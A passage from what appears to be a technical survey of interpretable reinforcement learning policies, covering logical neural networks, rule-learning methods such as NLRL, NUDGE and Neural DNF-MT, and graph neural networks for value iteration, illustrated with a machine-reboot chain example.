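A suitable β exists only if the left-hand side is no larger than the right-hand side, which rearranges to

w((n + 1)α − n) ≥ 2α − 1

The right-hand side is positive because α is greater than one half. The bracket must therefore be positive, so α must exceed n/(n + 1). Unequal weights don't help, because the input with the smallest weight must still be able to make the AND false.

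The limit arises because a neuron with equal weights responds only to the total shortfall of its inputs from 1. If all n inputs are only just true, the total is n(1 − α). If one is only just false and the rest are completely true, the total is α. With α = 0.8 and four inputs, both totals are 0.8, so the neuron gives the same output in both cases. At this threshold, two inputs each need a weight of at least 1.5, three each need at least 3, and no equal weight works for four.

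In the machine chain, the rule for rebooting machine 14 has fourteen conditions, which are that machine 14 is down and that the other thirteen are up. A rule of this length needs α above 14/15, or about 0.933. With α = 0.95, every value between 0.05 and 0.95 counts as neither true nor false, including a value such as 0.9 from a sensor or another network. If the operator knows exactly which machines are down, α can be 1 and the AND can have any length.

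A long AND can also be split into nested pairs, each of which needs only α > 2/3. But there are many ways to group fourteen conditions, and Riegel and colleagues preferred a single neuron because it gives a simpler formula.

Another option is to relax the first constraint with a slack term sᵢ ≥ 0 for each input:

β − wᵢα − sᵢ ≤ 1 − α

Training then adds a penalty of sᵢwᵢ, which is 0 if either the slack or the weight is 0. Without slack, no weight could reach 0, because a weight of 0 would make the first constraint β ≤ 1 − α, while the second requires β ≥ α.

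With four inputs and α = 0.8, slack can make the constraints compatible in two ways. Training may reduce one weight to 0, which leaves a proper AND of the other three inputs, or it may keep four equal weights and give each input a slack of at least 0.6. In the second case, one input of 0.2 and three of 1 produce at least 0.8, so the "AND" is true although one of its conditions is false. Riegel describes ordinary neural networks as the special case in which the slacks are large. Checking whether a neuron still behaves like its label therefore requires looking at the slacks as well as the weights.

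Riegel and colleagues also propose a neuron that needs neither constraints nor slacks. Its activation function changes shape as the weights change, so that the boundaries for true and false inputs always lead to outputs of α and 1 − α. They state the limit on α for this version, where α must exceed

Σ wᵢ / (Σ wᵢ + largest weight)

For equal weights this is again n/(n + 1), but it falls towards one half as all weights except one approach 0. In exchange, each neuron has its own activation function, and an input with a low weight can be false without making the AND false. Riegel and colleagues consider the second effect desirable, because it is what a low weight should mean.

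### Bounds and inference in both directions

An LNN stores a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the truth value of every statement, so it can distinguish a statement that is half true from one whose truth value is unknown.

| Lower bound | Upper bound | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| at least α | at least α | true |
| at most 1 − α | at most 1 − α | false |
| at most 1 − α | at least α | unknown |
| above the upper bound | below the lower bound | contradiction |

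If nothing is known about a statement, its bounds start at 0 and 1. Many logic programs instead treat anything absent from their database as false. In the chain, that would mean assuming an unchecked machine isn't down.

Inference alternates between two passes. The upward pass computes the bounds of a formula from those of its parts. The downward pass uses the bounds of the formula and of all its parts but one to tighten the bounds of the remaining part. Take the rule "if machine 1 is up and machine 2 is down, reboot machine 2", with all weights and β at 1, and suppose that the rule is completely true. If machine 1 is certainly up and a sensor gives "machine 2 is down" the bounds 0.9 and 1, the upward pass gives the condition the same bounds. The downward pass then computes a lower bound for the action:

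L(action) ≥ L(condition) + L(rule) − 1 = 0.9 + 1 − 1 = 0.9

If nobody has checked machine 1, the condition's lower bound is 0 and the action remains unknown.

The same rule works in reverse. If the operator knows that machine 2 is down and that rebooting it would be wrong, the downward pass derives that the rule's condition is false, and therefore that machine 1 is down. An ordinary network trained to choose actions can't make this inference, because it computes only from inputs to outputs.

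Lower bounds can only rise and upper bounds can only fall, so the bounds cannot oscillate. Riegel and colleagues prove that the passes converge for formulas without variables. With one choice of activation functions, the bounds are also valid for probabilities, even if the statements are not independent. For example, if two statements each have a probability of 0.8, the probability of their AND is between 0.6 and 0.8.

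The two passes are sound but not complete, as Riegel acknowledges, because they don't track how truth values depend on each other. If nothing is known about statement A, both "A" and "not A" have bounds of 0 and 1. "A or not A" then gets a lower bound of 0 and stays unknown, although it is always true. *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020) claims sound and complete inference for LNNs, but for a separate proof system. For Łukasiewicz logic, the corresponding decision procedure solves a mixed-integer program, and Riegel presents the two passes as an alternative that requires less computation.

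The missing conclusions did not matter in the early tests. On a synthetic database of 102,707 facts about a university, the LNN of Riegel and colleagues found every answer to 14 standard queries. The established reasoner Stardog did too, while two other systems found 72% and 78% of the answers on average. The LNN also proved all 25 theorems in a test from a large public library. Of 937 problems, these were the only ones without functions or equality, which LNNs did not support, and all 25 were at the easiest level.

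### Training against contradictions

Training adjusts the weights and β, and sometimes the bounds of the rules and facts as well. It minimizes

E + Σ max(0, L − U) + Σ sᵢwᵢ

subject to the constraints on each neuron. E is an ordinary prediction error, such as the squared difference between outputs and labels. The second term is the contradiction loss, which sums the amount by which lower bounds exceed upper bounds. If a rule gives an action a lower bound of 0.9 while other evidence gives it an upper bound of 0.3, the loss is 0.6. This term needs no labels, because it arises whenever the rules and facts disagree. Methods such as Frank–Wolfe can handle the linear constraints, but the objective isn't convex, so training may settle on weights that are not the best.

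An LNN could avoid all contradictions by making every statement unknown. Riegel and colleagues therefore also rewarded tight bounds and closeness to the original facts in an experiment about smoking, cancer and friendship among eight people. Their eight rules produced 121 contradictions, and training removed them all, mostly by weakening the facts and rules. The rule that smokers get cancer ended with a lower bound of 0.5, while all the learned weights stayed between 0.96 and 1. The experiment shows that an LNN can tolerate inconsistent knowledge, but it gives little evidence about whether people can discover rules by reading weights.

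Riegel and colleagues added a false statement to the university database, that people obtain their degrees from persons, and a true one, that no university is a person. The contradiction appeared at the neuron for the false statement. After they reduced its weight, the LNN again answered all 14 queries correctly. They note that finding such a simple conflict takes no deep reasoning.

### Rules about objects

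The fourteen-condition rule for machine 14 is long because it names every machine. A first-order formula uses variables instead. With the predicates down(x), "machine x is down", and above(y, x), "machine y is above machine x", the optimal policy for the chain is a single rule:

if down(x) and not ∃y (above(y, x) and down(y)), then reboot(x)

The symbol ∃y means "there is some y such that". The rule covers every machine that is down and has no down machine above it.

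To evaluate such a formula, an LNN grounds it, which means substituting actual objects for the variables. Each neuron keeps a table of bounds with one row per object or combination of objects. In the chain, down has 14 rows and above has 14 × 14 = 196. If machines 5 and 10 are down, inference proceeds as follows:

1. The inner AND joins the two tables on y. For x = 10, the row with y = 5 is true. For x = 5, every row is false.
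2. The neuron for ∃ takes the maximum over y, which is 0 for machines 1 to 5 and 1 for machines 6 to 14.
3. The network negates this and combines it with down(x). Only machine 5 satisfies both conditions.
4. The downward pass gives reboot(5) a lower bound of 1.

The action reboot(10) remains unknown rather than false because the rule gives only a sufficient condition for rebooting a machine. Ruling out the other reboots would require a second rule with "only if".

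This form also avoids the limit on α. Both ANDs have two inputs, and a maximum doesn't add the shortfalls of its inputs, so any α above 2/3 works for any number of machines. All rows share the same weights, so the rule stays the same for a chain of thirty-four machines.

The tables can get large, however, because the number of rows is the number of objects raised to the number of variables. With thirty-four machines, the table for *above* would have 1,156 rows. Some rules in the smoking experiment had four variables, which gives 4,096 combinations for only eight people. Riegel and colleagues suggest storing only the rows that matter for the question at hand. Their convergence proof doesn't cover formulas with variables, because inference can add new rows as it runs.

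### Reading a rule from the weights

A trained LNN is easiest to read when each weight is either clearly positive or exactly 0. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (Graf and Emami, 2024) gives the example of a model of the day's weather that begins as "cold and rainy". The training examples include a cold, rainy day and a cold, dry one, and the LNN learns that the correct description is "cold".

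With the numbers used earlier (α = 0.8, weights of 1.5 and β = 1.4), a cold, dry day gives 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, which the neuron clamps to 0, although the target is 1. The derivative of the unclamped result with respect to an input's weight is xᵢ − 1. For "rainy" this is −1 on a dry day, so training lowers that weight. With ordinary clamping, the gradient would be 0, because the output stays at 0 when the weight changes slightly. Riegel and colleagues therefore clamp the value but compute the gradient as if they hadn't.

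If β stays at 1.4, the examples stop affecting the weight of "rainy" once it falls to 0.4, because a cold, dry day then scores 1. The penalty on the product of slack and weight reduces the weight to 0. The neuron then ignores rain, so a person can delete "rainy" from the rule.

The weight of "cold" gets no gradient in this example. Both days are cold, so xᵢ − 1 is 0 and the weight keeps its starting value. If the original rule had been "cold and rainy and a weekday", and both examples came from weekdays, the weight of "weekday" would also have stayed the same. A large weight can therefore mean that a condition matters, or only that the condition was true in every training example.

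Intermediate weights are harder to interpret. Suppose training stops with weights of 1.5 for "cold" and 0.5 for "rainy", and with β = 1.2. These values require a slack of 0.6 for "rainy".

| Cold | Rainy | Output | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | neither |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | neither |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | false |

Neither "cold" nor "cold and rainy" describes this neuron. On a cold day, the output is unaffected if "rainy" is only just false, but undecided if "rainy" is completely false. Rounding the weight up or down makes the rule readable but changes it, just as hardening a soft tree changes its policy. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* describes another architecture, unrelated to IBM's, that turns continuous weights into a discrete formula in a step called crystallization.

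In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), the weights after this step are the formula, so nobody has to interpret a weight of 0.5. Testing then has to be done on the discrete formula.

The size of a weight can also be misleading. A textbook supplement on LNNs, *Supplement to Chapter 6*, explains that weights express absolute importance, not shares of a total. Two weights of 1.5 with β = 1.4 produce the same output as two weights of 3 with β = 2 whenever both inputs are clearly true or false. The outputs differ only for intermediate inputs. For example, inputs of 0.9 and 0.6 produce 0.65 with the first setting and 0.5 with the second. The supplement calls β somewhat less interpretable than the weights, and Riegel and colleagues agree that it isn't easy to interpret. The output is also an interval, which may lie only partly in the true region, so users need a convention for when to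 act on it.

### Where the rules and predicates come from

Gradient descent adjusts the weights of existing formulas, so someone has to supply a template, a deliberately broad formula from which training removes conditions. Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, use LNNs to learn rules from noisy data. They argue that fixed logical operators fit such data less well, while methods only loosely based on logic produce "rules" that are hard to interpret. According to the survey *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), their method builds the network from a template and converts the trained network into a set of rules.

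A broad template can make rules harder to learn. For the chain, a template that makes no assumptions would contain 28 conditions, "up" and "down" for each of the 14 machines. A rule could require each machine to be up, require it to be down or ignore it, which allows 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, consistent rules for a single action. An AND with 28 inputs also needs α above 28/29, or about 0.966, unless slack relaxes the constraints. Graf and Emami warn that the number of possible rules grows exponentially and can become unmanageable even for gradient-based methods.

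The template must also contain the right predicates. The one-line rule for the chain uses above(y, x), so a network whose template contains only down(x) cannot learn it. When states consist of measurements, these must be converted into predicates, for example by deciding which temperatures count as "cold". Graf and Emami, who work on controlling heating and cooling in buildings, found this conversion far from trivial. A person can set the boundary by hand, or another network can learn it. If a network learns it, "cold" is only a label for whatever that network computes, and the rule meets Lipton's decomposability criterion only if someone has checked that the label fits.

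## Logical rules learned as policies

In the most direct application of an LNN to an MDP, a linear program still does the solving. IBM Research's *Logical Neural Networks to Serve Decision Making with Meaning* studies a supply chain with several stages and proceeds in this order:

1. An LNN helps a technical expert decide which variables to keep in the description of the state.
2. The dual linear program computes a policy for the MDP with those variables.
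3. The researchers run this policy in a simulator to generate data.
4. An LNN learns rules from the data.

The last step, policy mapping, uses an LNN instead of a tree learner. According to the study, the shorter state description would help technical experts, and the rules would help business users, who would find them easier to work with than the usual MDP policy.

The choice of variables can reduce the achievable reward before the solver starts. In the machine chain, leaving out machine 14 halves the number of states without lowering the reward, because the operator can reboot machine 14 whenever all the others are up. Leaving out machine 5 also halves the number of states, but the operator can no longer see whether machine 5 is down. When machines 5 and 10 are down, the best fixed policy is then to reboot machine 10 first and machine 5 once all the others are up, which gives a reward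 of 130 instead of 135.

The training data also limits which rules an LNN can learn. From that same start, the optimal policy visits only three states. An LNN trained on them could learn to reboot machine 5 before machine 10, but not what to do when machine 1 is down.

### Learning rules from reward

In *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021) trained LNN policies without a solved policy to copy. Their agent plays Coin-Collector, a text game in which it reads room descriptions and types two-word commands such as "go east" to find a coin.

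A parser first extracts facts from the text, such as which exits the room has. ConceptNet, a database of word meanings, then classifies "east" as a direction and "coin" as money, and each category has its own LNN. This consists of a layer of ANDs that feed into one OR. During training, rewards determine when to add an AND and how to change the weights. Afterwards, a person can read the rules from the connections with high weights. On games of medium difficulty, the agent learned three:

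- If you find x and x is money, take x.
- If x is an exit that you haven't visited and it isn't the way you first came in, go x.
- If you have visited all exits and x is the way you first came in, go x.

The agent thus explores new rooms and turns back at dead ends. Kimura and colleagues trained it on 50 small games and tested it on 50 unseen games, some up to five times as long. The table shows the results for the hardest games.

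| Method | Input | Reward after 100 epochs | Reward after 2,000 epochs | Steps after 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | text | 0.00 | 0.04 | 96.6 |
| Neural logic machine | 26 facts | 0.01 | 0.66 | 64.0 |
| Ordinary network | 26 facts | 0.19 | 0.97 | 46.3 |
| LNN conjunctions, then ordinary network | 26 facts | 0.24 | 0.97 | 47.4 |
| LNN rules | 26 facts, grouped by category | 0.95 | 1.00 | 42.0 |

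The facts account for most of the final score. An ordinary network given them reached 0.97, while one given text stayed near zero. Kimura and colleagues prepared these 26 facts by hand, including a record of visited rooms that serves as the agent's memory. The LNN adds faster learning and readable rules. It seems to learn faster because one rule about x covers all four directions, so what the agent learns from going east also applies to going north. Logical conjunctions alone don't explain the speed, because feeding them into an ordinary network helped little.

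Related IBM work differs in how much knowledge people supply in advance. *LOA* (2021) demonstrates text-game agents and builds on a method that puts predefined knowledge into the logical network. In *Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues use a general-purpose parser to turn text into facts before learning the rules. They report better results than deep reinforcement learning on unseen games, with fewer training interactions.

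### Learning a model and planning with it

An LNN can also learn what actions do and leave the choice of action to a planner. Agravante and Tatsubori (2022) did this on a set of household text games in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Text-Based Game Playing Agents*. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic World Models with Conversational Proprioception*, Agravante, Kimura and colleagues (2023) argue that an explicit world model is promising for explainability, one of the main reasons to use such agents. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) is a later paper on the same idea.

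A logical model of this type lists the conditions each action requires and the facts it makes true or false. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. For the machine chain, the model would need only one line: reboot(x) makes down(x) false.

This line is easier to read than any policy for the chain, but it doesn't specify which machine to reboot. If machines 5 and 10 are down and the goal is to have every machine up, a planner that minimizes the number of steps finds two plans of equal length. Starting with machine 5 earns more reward, but the planner would have to take rewards into account to prefer that plan. A person also has to run the planner or repeat its search by hand to know the next action, so a readable model doesn't make the policy simulatable.

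### Three designs for controlling a building

Graf and Emami tested a differentiable tree, an LNN model with a planner and an LNN policy on simulated heating and cooling of buildings, a natural application because simple rules already control these systems in most buildings.

The tree controlled the thermostat of a simulated house where electricity costs ten times as much between noon and 6 pm. It was a soft tree, trained by reinforcement learning to keep the house comfortable at low cost. Graf and Emami compared it with a deep network and with a rule they wrote by hand:

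- If electricity is expensive now, set the thermostat to 30 °C, which effectively turns the cooling off.
- Otherwise, if electricity will soon be expensive, set it to 15 °C.
- Otherwise, set it to 20 °C.

They tuned or trained each controller on June weather and tested it on nine other months as well. The handwritten rule did best overall but did badly in cool months, probably because it cooled the house before noon even when there was no need. The deep network did no better than the tree. However, the network received 26 variables, the tree four and the rule two, so the results don't isolate the effect of the policy's form.

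The handwritten rule is a small tree, so Graf and Emami could also start training from it. In June, trees trained this way cost about as much to run as the rule. Starting from the rule didn't always work, because a high learning rate or a lot of exploration could move the tree far from it in a single step. The tree was then no better than one that started at random.

These trees were also hard to read. The training algorithm needed continuous actions, so the tree took a weighted average of its possible settings rather than choosing one. If it gave 15 °C a probability of 0.6 and 30 °C 0.4, it would set the thermostat to 21 °C. Trees that started from the handwritten rule usually stayed close enough to it to be rounded into hard tests, but trees that started randomly did not. Penalties that pushed each node towards a single variable had mixed success.

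For the LNN model, Graf and Emami imagined a house with a switch whose purpose is unknown. They gave the LNN two predicates, "cold" and the deliberately irrelevant "red", and ran the simulator on all four combinations of truth values, pulling the switch each time. The LNN gave "red" a weight of 0 and learned that the switch works when the house is cold and makes it no longer cold. The planner then produced the obvious plan of pulling the switch. Trying every combination is easy with two predicates, but the fourteen machines of the chain have 16,384 combinations, each with fourteen possible reboots.

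The third design put an LNN policy inside a differentiable simulator, so gradient descent could compute how each weight affects the total cost of an episode. The temperature falls by 1 unit per step with the cooling on and rises by 0.1 with it off. Both cooling and discomfort cost money. Starting from the template "if hot and fake, turn on the cooling", where "fake" is random, training removed "fake" and left the optimal rule. In a harder version, power was expensive at one time step and the template was "(hot and power is cheap) or (fake 1 and fake 2)". Training kept the first half, which was again optimal. Since the template already contained the correct rule, training only had to remove the random part.

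Graf and Emami conclude that more learnable representations are less interpretable, because gradient descent needs smooth decisions and people need sharp ones. In the third design, they started with smooth decisions and sharpened them after each episode. This approach needs a differentiable simulator, which is rarely available.

Graf and Emami also found LNNs easier to read than trees, because the LNN weights almost always ended at 0 or 1. But the LNNs were tested on much easier tasks than the trees, with few predicates and an optimal solution that was a simple logical formula. Graf and Emami acknowledge that the question is far from settled for complex systems with noisy data. They suggest searching for a discrete solution and using a smooth version of the problem only to compute bounds. OMDT does this for trees, but it needs the transition probabilities.

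### Choosing among complete rules

While an LNN puts weights on the conditions inside a formula, other methods generate complete rules and learn a weight for each one. Jiang and Luo (2019) introduced one such method, NLRL, in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*. The user specifies templates that limit how many variables a rule may have and whether it may use invented predicates, which are auxiliary concepts that the program defines itself. NLRL generates every rule that fits a template and gives the competing candidates for each rule weights that add up to 1. It then applies the weighted rules to the known facts for several rounds to give each action a value between 0 and 1.

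If the action values add up to less than 1, NLRL distributes the remaining probability evenly over all actions. A rule with a low weight therefore leaves the agent often acting at random, so training pushes the weights of useful rules towards 1, which makes the rules easier to read. If NLRL rescaled the values instead, a rule with a low weight could still control the agent as long as it outweighed the others.

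Jiang and Luo trained the agent to rearrange four blocks and to walk along a cliff on a 5 × 5 grid. They then tested it on other starting positions and larger problems without retraining. The table shows some of the average returns.

| Task | NLRL | Ordinary network | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstacking 4 blocks (training) | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Unstacking 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
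| Stacking 4 blocks (training) | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Stacking 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Cliff with wind (training) | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Cliff with wind, start at top left | 0.726 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Cliff with wind, 6 × 6 grid | 0.345 | −1.110 | 0.748 |

NLRL generalized much better than the ordinary network to tasks with more blocks. But the comparison disadvantages the ordinary network, which has separate inputs for each block and was never trained with a fifth, sixth or seventh. When a random wind pushed the agent towards the cliff, NLRL fell well short of the optimum on the larger grid, and the ordinary network did better from all three new starting positions on the original grid.

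The learned rules helped identify a flaw in the stacking policy. NLRL learned to move single blocks from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. But the task begins with every block on the floor, so the agent has to move at random until it builds such a column. Of the 25 possible moves, 12 put one block on another, so this takes about two attempts on average. The wasted attempts lower the return by about 0.02, which explains most of the gap between 0.910 and the optimal 0.940.

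The rules took some effort to interpret. The stacking policy uses four invented predicates, pred1 to pred4, and Jiang and Luo found no meaningful interpretation for pred1 on its own. In the cliff task, one rule has the agent go left if a number is its own successor. This condition is never true, so the agent has in effect learned never to go left, even though the rule has a weight of 0.653.

NLRL's main difficulty is the number of candidate rules. If a rule for the chain can use the predicates down, up and above with three variables, there are 15 possible conditions, which can form 105 pairs but 1,365 sets of four.

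*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, which uses a trained neural network to find promising rules. NUDGE starts with a very general rule for each action and adds one condition at a time. It scores each new rule by how well its choices agree with the network's, adjusted for how often its conditions hold, and keeps the best few. Reinforcement learning then sets the weights of the selected rules. For rules with four conditions from the list of 15, keeping the ten best at each stage, this search would score at most 405 rules instead of 1,365. Like greedy tree growing, it can miss conditions that only help in combination. It also needs a good network, and if that network never takes an action, the search for rules about that action is random.

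The selection improved performance in three games that Delfosse and colleagues adapted to require logical reasoning. In one, where the agent must eat small fish and avoid large ones, NUDGE did better with six rules than an unguided version with 30. The next table shows average returns when the games changed after training.

| Change to the game | Random | Neural network | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
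| Colour instead of size decides which fish are dangerous | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| Larger world with five enemies instead of one | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Chests and keys in different colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

Delfosse and colleagues replaced the predicate "is bigger" with "same colour" in the policy for the fish game. They made no such change to the network, so the result shows that a person can easily adapt the rules, not that the agent adapts by itself. In the other two games, they left both agents unchanged.

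Delfosse and colleagues also made the published rules easier to read by adding labels such as "to key". NUDGE itself distinguishes two rules for going right only by number. A reader checking the policy should therefore look at a rule's conditions as well as its name.

### Making soft rules crisp

Rules with weights can behave differently from the same rules without them. When Delfosse and colleagues set all weights to 1 in the game with chests and keys, the average return fell from 5.66 to 0.51, slightly below random play. The weights are part of the policy, so a person who reads only the rules may predict the wrong action.

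Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, designed a network that can become an ordinary logic program after training. Like Kimura and colleagues' network, it has a layer of ANDs followed by a layer of ORs, a structure that logicians call disjunctive normal form (DNF). True is 1 and false is −1. An AND computes

tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|

and counts as true if the result is positive. A negative weight means "not". Training gradually increases β from a tenth of this value to its full size, because the network may fail to learn any rules if it has to behave logically from the start.

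With equal weights, this is a proper AND for any number of inputs, but with unequal weights it may not be. Suppose the weights for A, B and C are 6, 2 and 2, so β is −4.

| A | B | C | Before tanh | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 6 | true |
| true | true | false | 2 | true |
| true | false | false | −2 | false |
| false | true | true | −6 | false |

This node computes "A and (B or C)". To extract rules, Baugh and colleagues first remove connections that make little or no difference. They then choose a threshold and set every weight below it to 0 and every other weight to 6 or −6, depending on its sign. A threshold of 2 or less turns the node into "A and B and C", while a threshold between 2 and 6 turns it into "A", so no threshold preserves the original rule. The LNN's constraints are meant to prevent such cases, but slack can allow them.

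The same problem occurred in one of their experiments. An action depended on three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the condition with weight 0.76 was true, and the action stayed off. After thresholding, all three conditions counted equally, so the action switched on and the program prescribed two actions at once.

Baugh and colleagues measured how much performance was lost in rule extraction on several tasks. In blackjack, their network won 42.2% of games before extraction and 40.8% afterwards, compared with 42.8% for an ordinary network. In a task where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, they could not train their network by reinforcement learning, so they trained it to copy an ordinary network instead. The extracted policy failed to finish within 200 steps from about 3 of 300 starting states.

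Extraction worked better in a corridor with three doors. The agent sees a 3 × 3 area and has to turn, open the doors and walk to the end. Six of 32 training runs failed to solve the task. Twenty-five of the other 26 produced logic programs that reached the goal in the fewest possible steps. Four extra loss terms encouraged clear truth values, though some also made training less likely to find a good solution.

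People can also edit the resulting policies. Baugh and colleagues changed the corridor task so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of walking onto it. They rewrote the rules by hand and loaded them back into the network, which solved the new task in the fewest steps without retraining. An ordinary network trained on the old task failed on the new one. For policies that always take exactly one action at each step, Baugh and colleagues prove that the network with thresholded weights and the logic program give the same answers. A person can therefore read the program while the network, which is much faster, runs the system.

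When the best policy is random, the extracted program lists a probability for each action. In a small corridor where the agent can see only whether there are walls beside it, one rule covers the case with no walls and chooses left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419. Such a program can need a separate rule for every combination of AND outputs, which means up to 2^n rules for n ANDs. Running these programs was so slow that Baugh and colleagues instead evaluated the thresholded network, whose probabilities matched the programs' to three decimal places.

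### Missing predicates and wrong facts

All these methods depend on the predicates available to them. Delfosse and colleagues note that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if its language is expressive enough. The logic in NLRL has no "not", so Jiang and Luo had to supply a predicate for blocks with nothing on top. For the same reason, NLRL couldn't directly express the rule "reboot a down machine if no machine above it is down". It would need a predicate clear(x), meaning that every machine above x is up. It could in principle invent one if someone supplied the predicate "up" and the order of the machines:

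- Machine 1 is clear.
- A machine is clear if the one directly above it is clear and up.
- If a machine is clear and down, reboot it.

However, the second line defines "clear" in terms of itself, so NLRL would need about as many rounds of deduction as there are machines. The definition also needs two rules, but Jiang and Luo allowed only one per invented predicate.

Baugh and colleagues let a neural network invent predicates from the agent's view of the corridor. The extracted rules read like "if a5 and a8, turn right", and a solver looks for a short definition of a5 in terms of the original observations. The agent no longer depends on a vocabulary chosen by people, but a person has to understand such definitions before the rules are useful. People can also edit only the rules, because the translation back into the network doesn't cover the part that invents predicates.

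Even with the right predicates, the facts may be wrong. Kimura and colleagues calculated most of their facts from the agent's history and word definitions, and Jiang and Luo converted states into facts with handwritten code. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents descriptions of the objects in each game, including their positions and types, so no detector had to extract these from the image. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well the rules work when perception is unreliable.

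Suppose only machine 10 in the chain is down, and each sensor has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting that a working machine is down. The rule checks all nine machines above machine 10, so there is a 17% chance that a false alarm sends the operator to the wrong machine. If the errors are independent from step to step, this does little harm, because a wasted step loses only 5 out of 140. But if the sensor on machine 3 is broken and always reports that machine 3 is down, the operator reboots it forever and collects 90.

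Soft truth values help if the sensor reports its own uncertainty. Suppose it gives "machine 3 is down" a value of 0.4, while machine 10 is certainly down. With all weights at 1, the rule then gives rebooting machine 10 a value of 0.6 and rebooting machine 3 a value of 0.4, so the operator correctly reboots machine 10. If the broken sensor reports 0.9 instead, the values are 0.1 for machine 10 and 0.9 for machine 3, and the operator is again stuck rebooting machine 3.

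## Graph neural networks as policies and value functions

A logical rule about machines works for a chain of any length because it refers to machines by variables instead of by name. A graph neural network (GNN) can likewise handle graphs of any size because it applies the same learned calculation to every node.

Researchers apply GNNs to MDPs using two kinds of graph. In a state graph, each node is a state of the MDP and the edges are possible transitions. In an object graph, the graph describes a single state, and each node is an object in that state, such as a machine. The chain of fourteen machines has a state graph with 16,384 nodes and an object graph with 14. With thirty-four machines, the numbers are 17 billion and 34, so only the object graph is practical when there are too many states to list.

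### Message passing

A GNN stores a vector h(v) for each node v and updates all the vectors in rounds, or layers. In each round, a node receives a message from each of its neighbours, combines the messages and computes its new vector:

m(v) = agg { M(h(v), h(w), e(w, v)) }, over all neighbours w of v

h′(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

Here e(w, v) describes the edge, M and U are small neural networks, and agg is a sum, average or maximum, so the order of the neighbours makes no difference. All nodes share the same M and U, so a trained network also runs on larger graphs. After the last round, a readout function turns the vectors into the output, for example by adding them and feeding the sum into another small network.

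For the machine chain, we can choose M and U by hand. Each machine's vector has two entries. The first is 1 if the machine is down, and the second starts at 0. In each round, every machine sends the larger of its two entries to the machine directly below, which stores it as its new second entry. With machines 5 and 10 down, the 1 from machine 5 moves down one machine per round and reaches machine 10 in round five. Machines 5 and 10 have identical vectors until then, but afterwards only machine 5 has the entries 1 and 0, which mark it as the machine to reboot. Thirteen rounds are enough for every state of the chain.

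### Value iteration on a graph of states

A sweep of value iteration has the same structure as a round of message passing. Deac, Bacon and Tang (2020), in *Graph neural induction of value iteration*, matched the two term by term. They build one graph for each action a, in which every state s has an edge to each state s′ that might follow:

- The message from s′ corresponds to γ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).
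- The aggregation adds up these messages.
- The update adds the reward R(s, a).
- The maximum over the graphs of all actions gives the new V(s).

In the earlier calculation for the chain with machines 5 and 10 down, 0.9 × 140 is the message for rebooting machine 5, and the update adds the reward of 9 to it.

The network has to learn these operations from examples of single sweeps. Deac, Bacon and Tang trained it on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. In the tests, they fed the network's outputs back into it until the outputs settled.

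| Test MDPs | States | Actions | Optimal action chosen | Mean squared error of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same size as in training | 20 | 5 | 98% | 0.46 |
| Random, larger | 100 | 20 | 99% | 5.15 |
| States in a line | 100 | 20 | 89% | 5.64 |
| Deterministic maze | about 20 | 8 | 70% | 4.95 |

On the larger random MDPs, the error in the values grew elevenfold without harming the policy, because choosing an action only requires ranking the options correctly. The network did worse on the maze, which Deac and colleagues attribute to training it on densely connected MDPs with random transitions. The simplified machine chain is deterministic, like the maze, so a network trained on such data might also do badly there.

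These tests include MDPs with uncertain outcomes, but the network needs every transition probability and reward as input. Ordinary value iteration computes exact values from the same inputs. The learned version is useful mainly as a component of a larger network that has to learn the MDP from experience.

Earlier networks of this type worked on maps. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) describes how Tamar and colleagues unrolled value iteration on a grid into a convolutional network, the kind used for images. Each cell exchanges information with its neighbours, and a move must have the same effect everywhere. *Generalized Value Iteration Networks* (2017) extended the idea to irregular graphs.

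*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (Deac, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) introduces XLVIN, a later system that doesn't need the state graph. One network learns to turn a state into a vector, and another learns to predict how each action changes that vector. XLVIN uses them to build a small tree of possible futures from the current state. A GNN that has already learned value iteration on artificial MDPs then passes messages through the tree. Some earlier planners predicted a single number for each reward and value, so prediction errors directly affected the calculation. XLVIN passes on whole vectors instead. It learned from less data than comparable agents across eight settings.

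However, the tree grows exponentially with depth. With fourteen possible reboots, a tree four steps deep has 14⁴ = 38,416 final nodes. When an action's outcome is random, XLVIN predicts the average of the possible next vectors, which may not represent any real state. In SysAdmin, for example, it would average a state where machine 6 fails with one where it survives, and planning from that average could be misleading.

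### A network over the objects in a state

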